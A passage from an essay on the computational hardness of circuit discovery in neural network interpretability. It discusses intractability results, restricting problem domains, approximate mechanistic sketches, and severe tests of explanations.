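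This objection is right, but the proof still counts against any promise of a fast method that works on every network. The criticism of heuristics in psychology also applies to circuit discovery. Someone who wants a minimum circuit but runs a program that removes one connection at a time should work out what that program finds, as Adolfi and colleagues tried to do with quasi-minimal circuits.

Another possibility is that the hardness comes from the formal definition rather than the research question, since the queries cover every possible perceptron, including ones that no training run would produce. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the same mismatch in psychology, where a theory can be intractable in general, yet modelers' algorithms run fast in simulations because these cover only part of the theory's domain. The remedy in both fields is to describe the relevant part of the domain and make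 it the new query. In a comment on Adolfi and van Rooij's talk, Leslie Blaha asked how their approach differs from being meticulous about one's assumptions. A good answer is that a list of assumptions does not show which of them make a problem hard. For circuits, the proofs showed that limiting depth helps little, while limiting the number of removable components helps a great deal.

Finally, an approximate understanding may be enough. Vilas and colleagues agree that an explanation with gaps, which they call a mechanistic sketch, can be useful if researchers treat it as a step toward a fuller explanation. The theorems on approximation do not rule this out, because they concern guarantees about a circuit's size, and a sketch can be informative even if its circuit is much larger than the smallest possible.

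Whether a sketch is good enough depends on its use. Researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model. This was real information about the model, but Hase and colleagues found that it did not reliably indicate where to edit a fact. Vilas and colleagues therefore ask for severe tests, which an explanation would probably fail if it were wrong. One way to check whether a method can provide such a test is to see whether it rejects a false explanation of a system whose design is already known.
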